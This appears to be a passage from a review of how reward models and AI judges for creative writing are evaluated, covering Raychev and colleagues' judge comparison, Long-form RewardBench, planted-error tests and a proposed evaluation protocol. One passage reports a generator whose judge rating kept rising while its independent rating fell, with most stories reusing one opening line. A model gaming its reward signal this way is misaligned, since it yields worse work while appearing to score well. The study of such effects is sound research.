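The average lead of 126 points means Gold would pick the story from the answer-only side about 67% of the time. The answer-only judges led in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval was entirely above zero. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons. The published results contain one training run per setting, and another might have turned out differently.

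The two kinds of judge differ in how they were trained as well as in whether they reason, so the table can't show that reasoning caused the problem. Raychev and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, using one thinking judge at several points in its training. Its accuracy was 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. The less accurate 250-step version trained the better generator, as rated by Gold.

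In another run, a generator trained by a thinking judge reached its highest Gold rating, 803, at step 320. By step 460, its Gold rating had fallen to 501, while its rating from the judge training it had risen from 1,808 to 1,972. The two ratings are on different scales, so only their directions can be compared. The judge's accuracy on human-written stories had not indicated that this would happen.

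Raychev and colleagues point out that two judges with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, and that some mistakes change a generator much more than others. Wrongly preferring one of two nearly equal endings may do little harm, but a judge that consistently rewards the same opening line may soon lead the generator to use it everywhere. The experiment didn't test whether this explains the results.

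The most serious limitation is that Gold is also an answer-only judge from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share the preferences of the small answer-only judges. Its 79% agreement with votes was measured on human-written stories, and nobody checked whether it agrees with readers about the generators' stories. When Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two sides, it picked the answer-only side 42 times (52.5%, with a margin of error of about 11 points). This result neither confirms nor rules out a moderate advantage.

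The stories also became repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage on the answer-only side began with the same line. Readers who saw a few of them together would probably object, regardless of how Gold rated them. The study is good evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor way to choose a judge for training, but weak evidence that answer-only judges lead to better stories.

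### Longer texts

LitBench's test stories are only a page or two long, so success on them may not carry over to longer stories, let alone novels. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on much longer texts. In the writing part, the judge must score the best of four texts above the other three, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best scalar reward model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 83.1%. A scalar model with only 3 billion parameters scored 78.6%, close to Claude Opus 4 at 79.4% and far above GPT-4o at 56.9%.

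However, language models also supplied the labels. GPT-4o scored the texts against a list of criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the resulting pairs. Yet GPT-4o then did very badly as a judge. Its verdicts seem to depend heavily on whether it scores texts against criteria or picks the best of four.

The winning texts in the writing part averaged 2,779 tokens and the losing ones 2,090. Huang and colleagues argue that detail is a real virtue in long texts, which may be true, but they don't report how a rule that always picks the longest text would score. Most of the winners also came from large commercial models and most of the losers from smaller ones, so a judge could do well by recognising the style of the stronger models.

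In another experiment, Huang and colleagues planted errors in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. One version of each answer contained false or harmful statements, and the other had acceptable statements in the same places. GPT-4o found the errors less reliably as the answers got longer, especially errors in the middle. A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters was less affected by length, but did best when the errors were near the end. Such a model might notice a contradiction in a story's last scene but miss the same one in the second scene. Tests with planted errors can't show whether it would recognise that the middle of a story is slow.

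*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes human-labelled pairs of creative texts of similar length, with a median of about 2,179 tokens. These pairs avoid two of the problems above, but there are only 263 of them, so the margin of error is about 6 points. That is small enough to identify a very poor judge but too large to distinguish between two good ones.

### What a convincing evaluation would include

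Suppose a developer has trained a small judge to choose endings for stories like the one about the clock. The developer should first compare it with a trivial rule, as the CARP study should have compared its scores with a flat guess. The obvious one is to always pick the longer text. A stricter comparison is a simple formula fitted to the same training pairs, using only features such as length, number of paragraphs and share of dialogue. If the judge matches human choices 75% of the time and the formula 70%, most of the judge's success may have little to do with the quality of the writing.

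The developer should also score each ending by likelihood and by PMI, using the language model the judge started from. Likelihood alone would be too easy to beat, but a judge that beats PMI has probably learned more than how well an ending fits its story.

Some of the test pairs should come from sources that contributed nothing to the training data, because random pairs held out from the same forum may share writers, prompts and voters with the training pairs. Jia and colleagues used a stricter split, keeping whole topics and whole types of criteria out of training. For stories, the developer could use another website, another group of readers and drafts by a generator whose work the judge has never scored. Reporting the results separately for each group of readers would also reveal opposite tastes that an average hides.

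Finally, people should read the drafts the judge selects. The fairest comparison is between its top-ranked draft, a random draft and a rival judge's top-ranked draft, all unlabelled and in random order. Fein and colleagues compared their judge's highest- and lowest-ranked drafts, which is an easier test because the judge only has to avoid the worst drafts. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points.

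If the judge will be used to train a generator, readers should also compare stories from several stages of that training. They should see multiple stories from each stage together so that they notice repeated lines.
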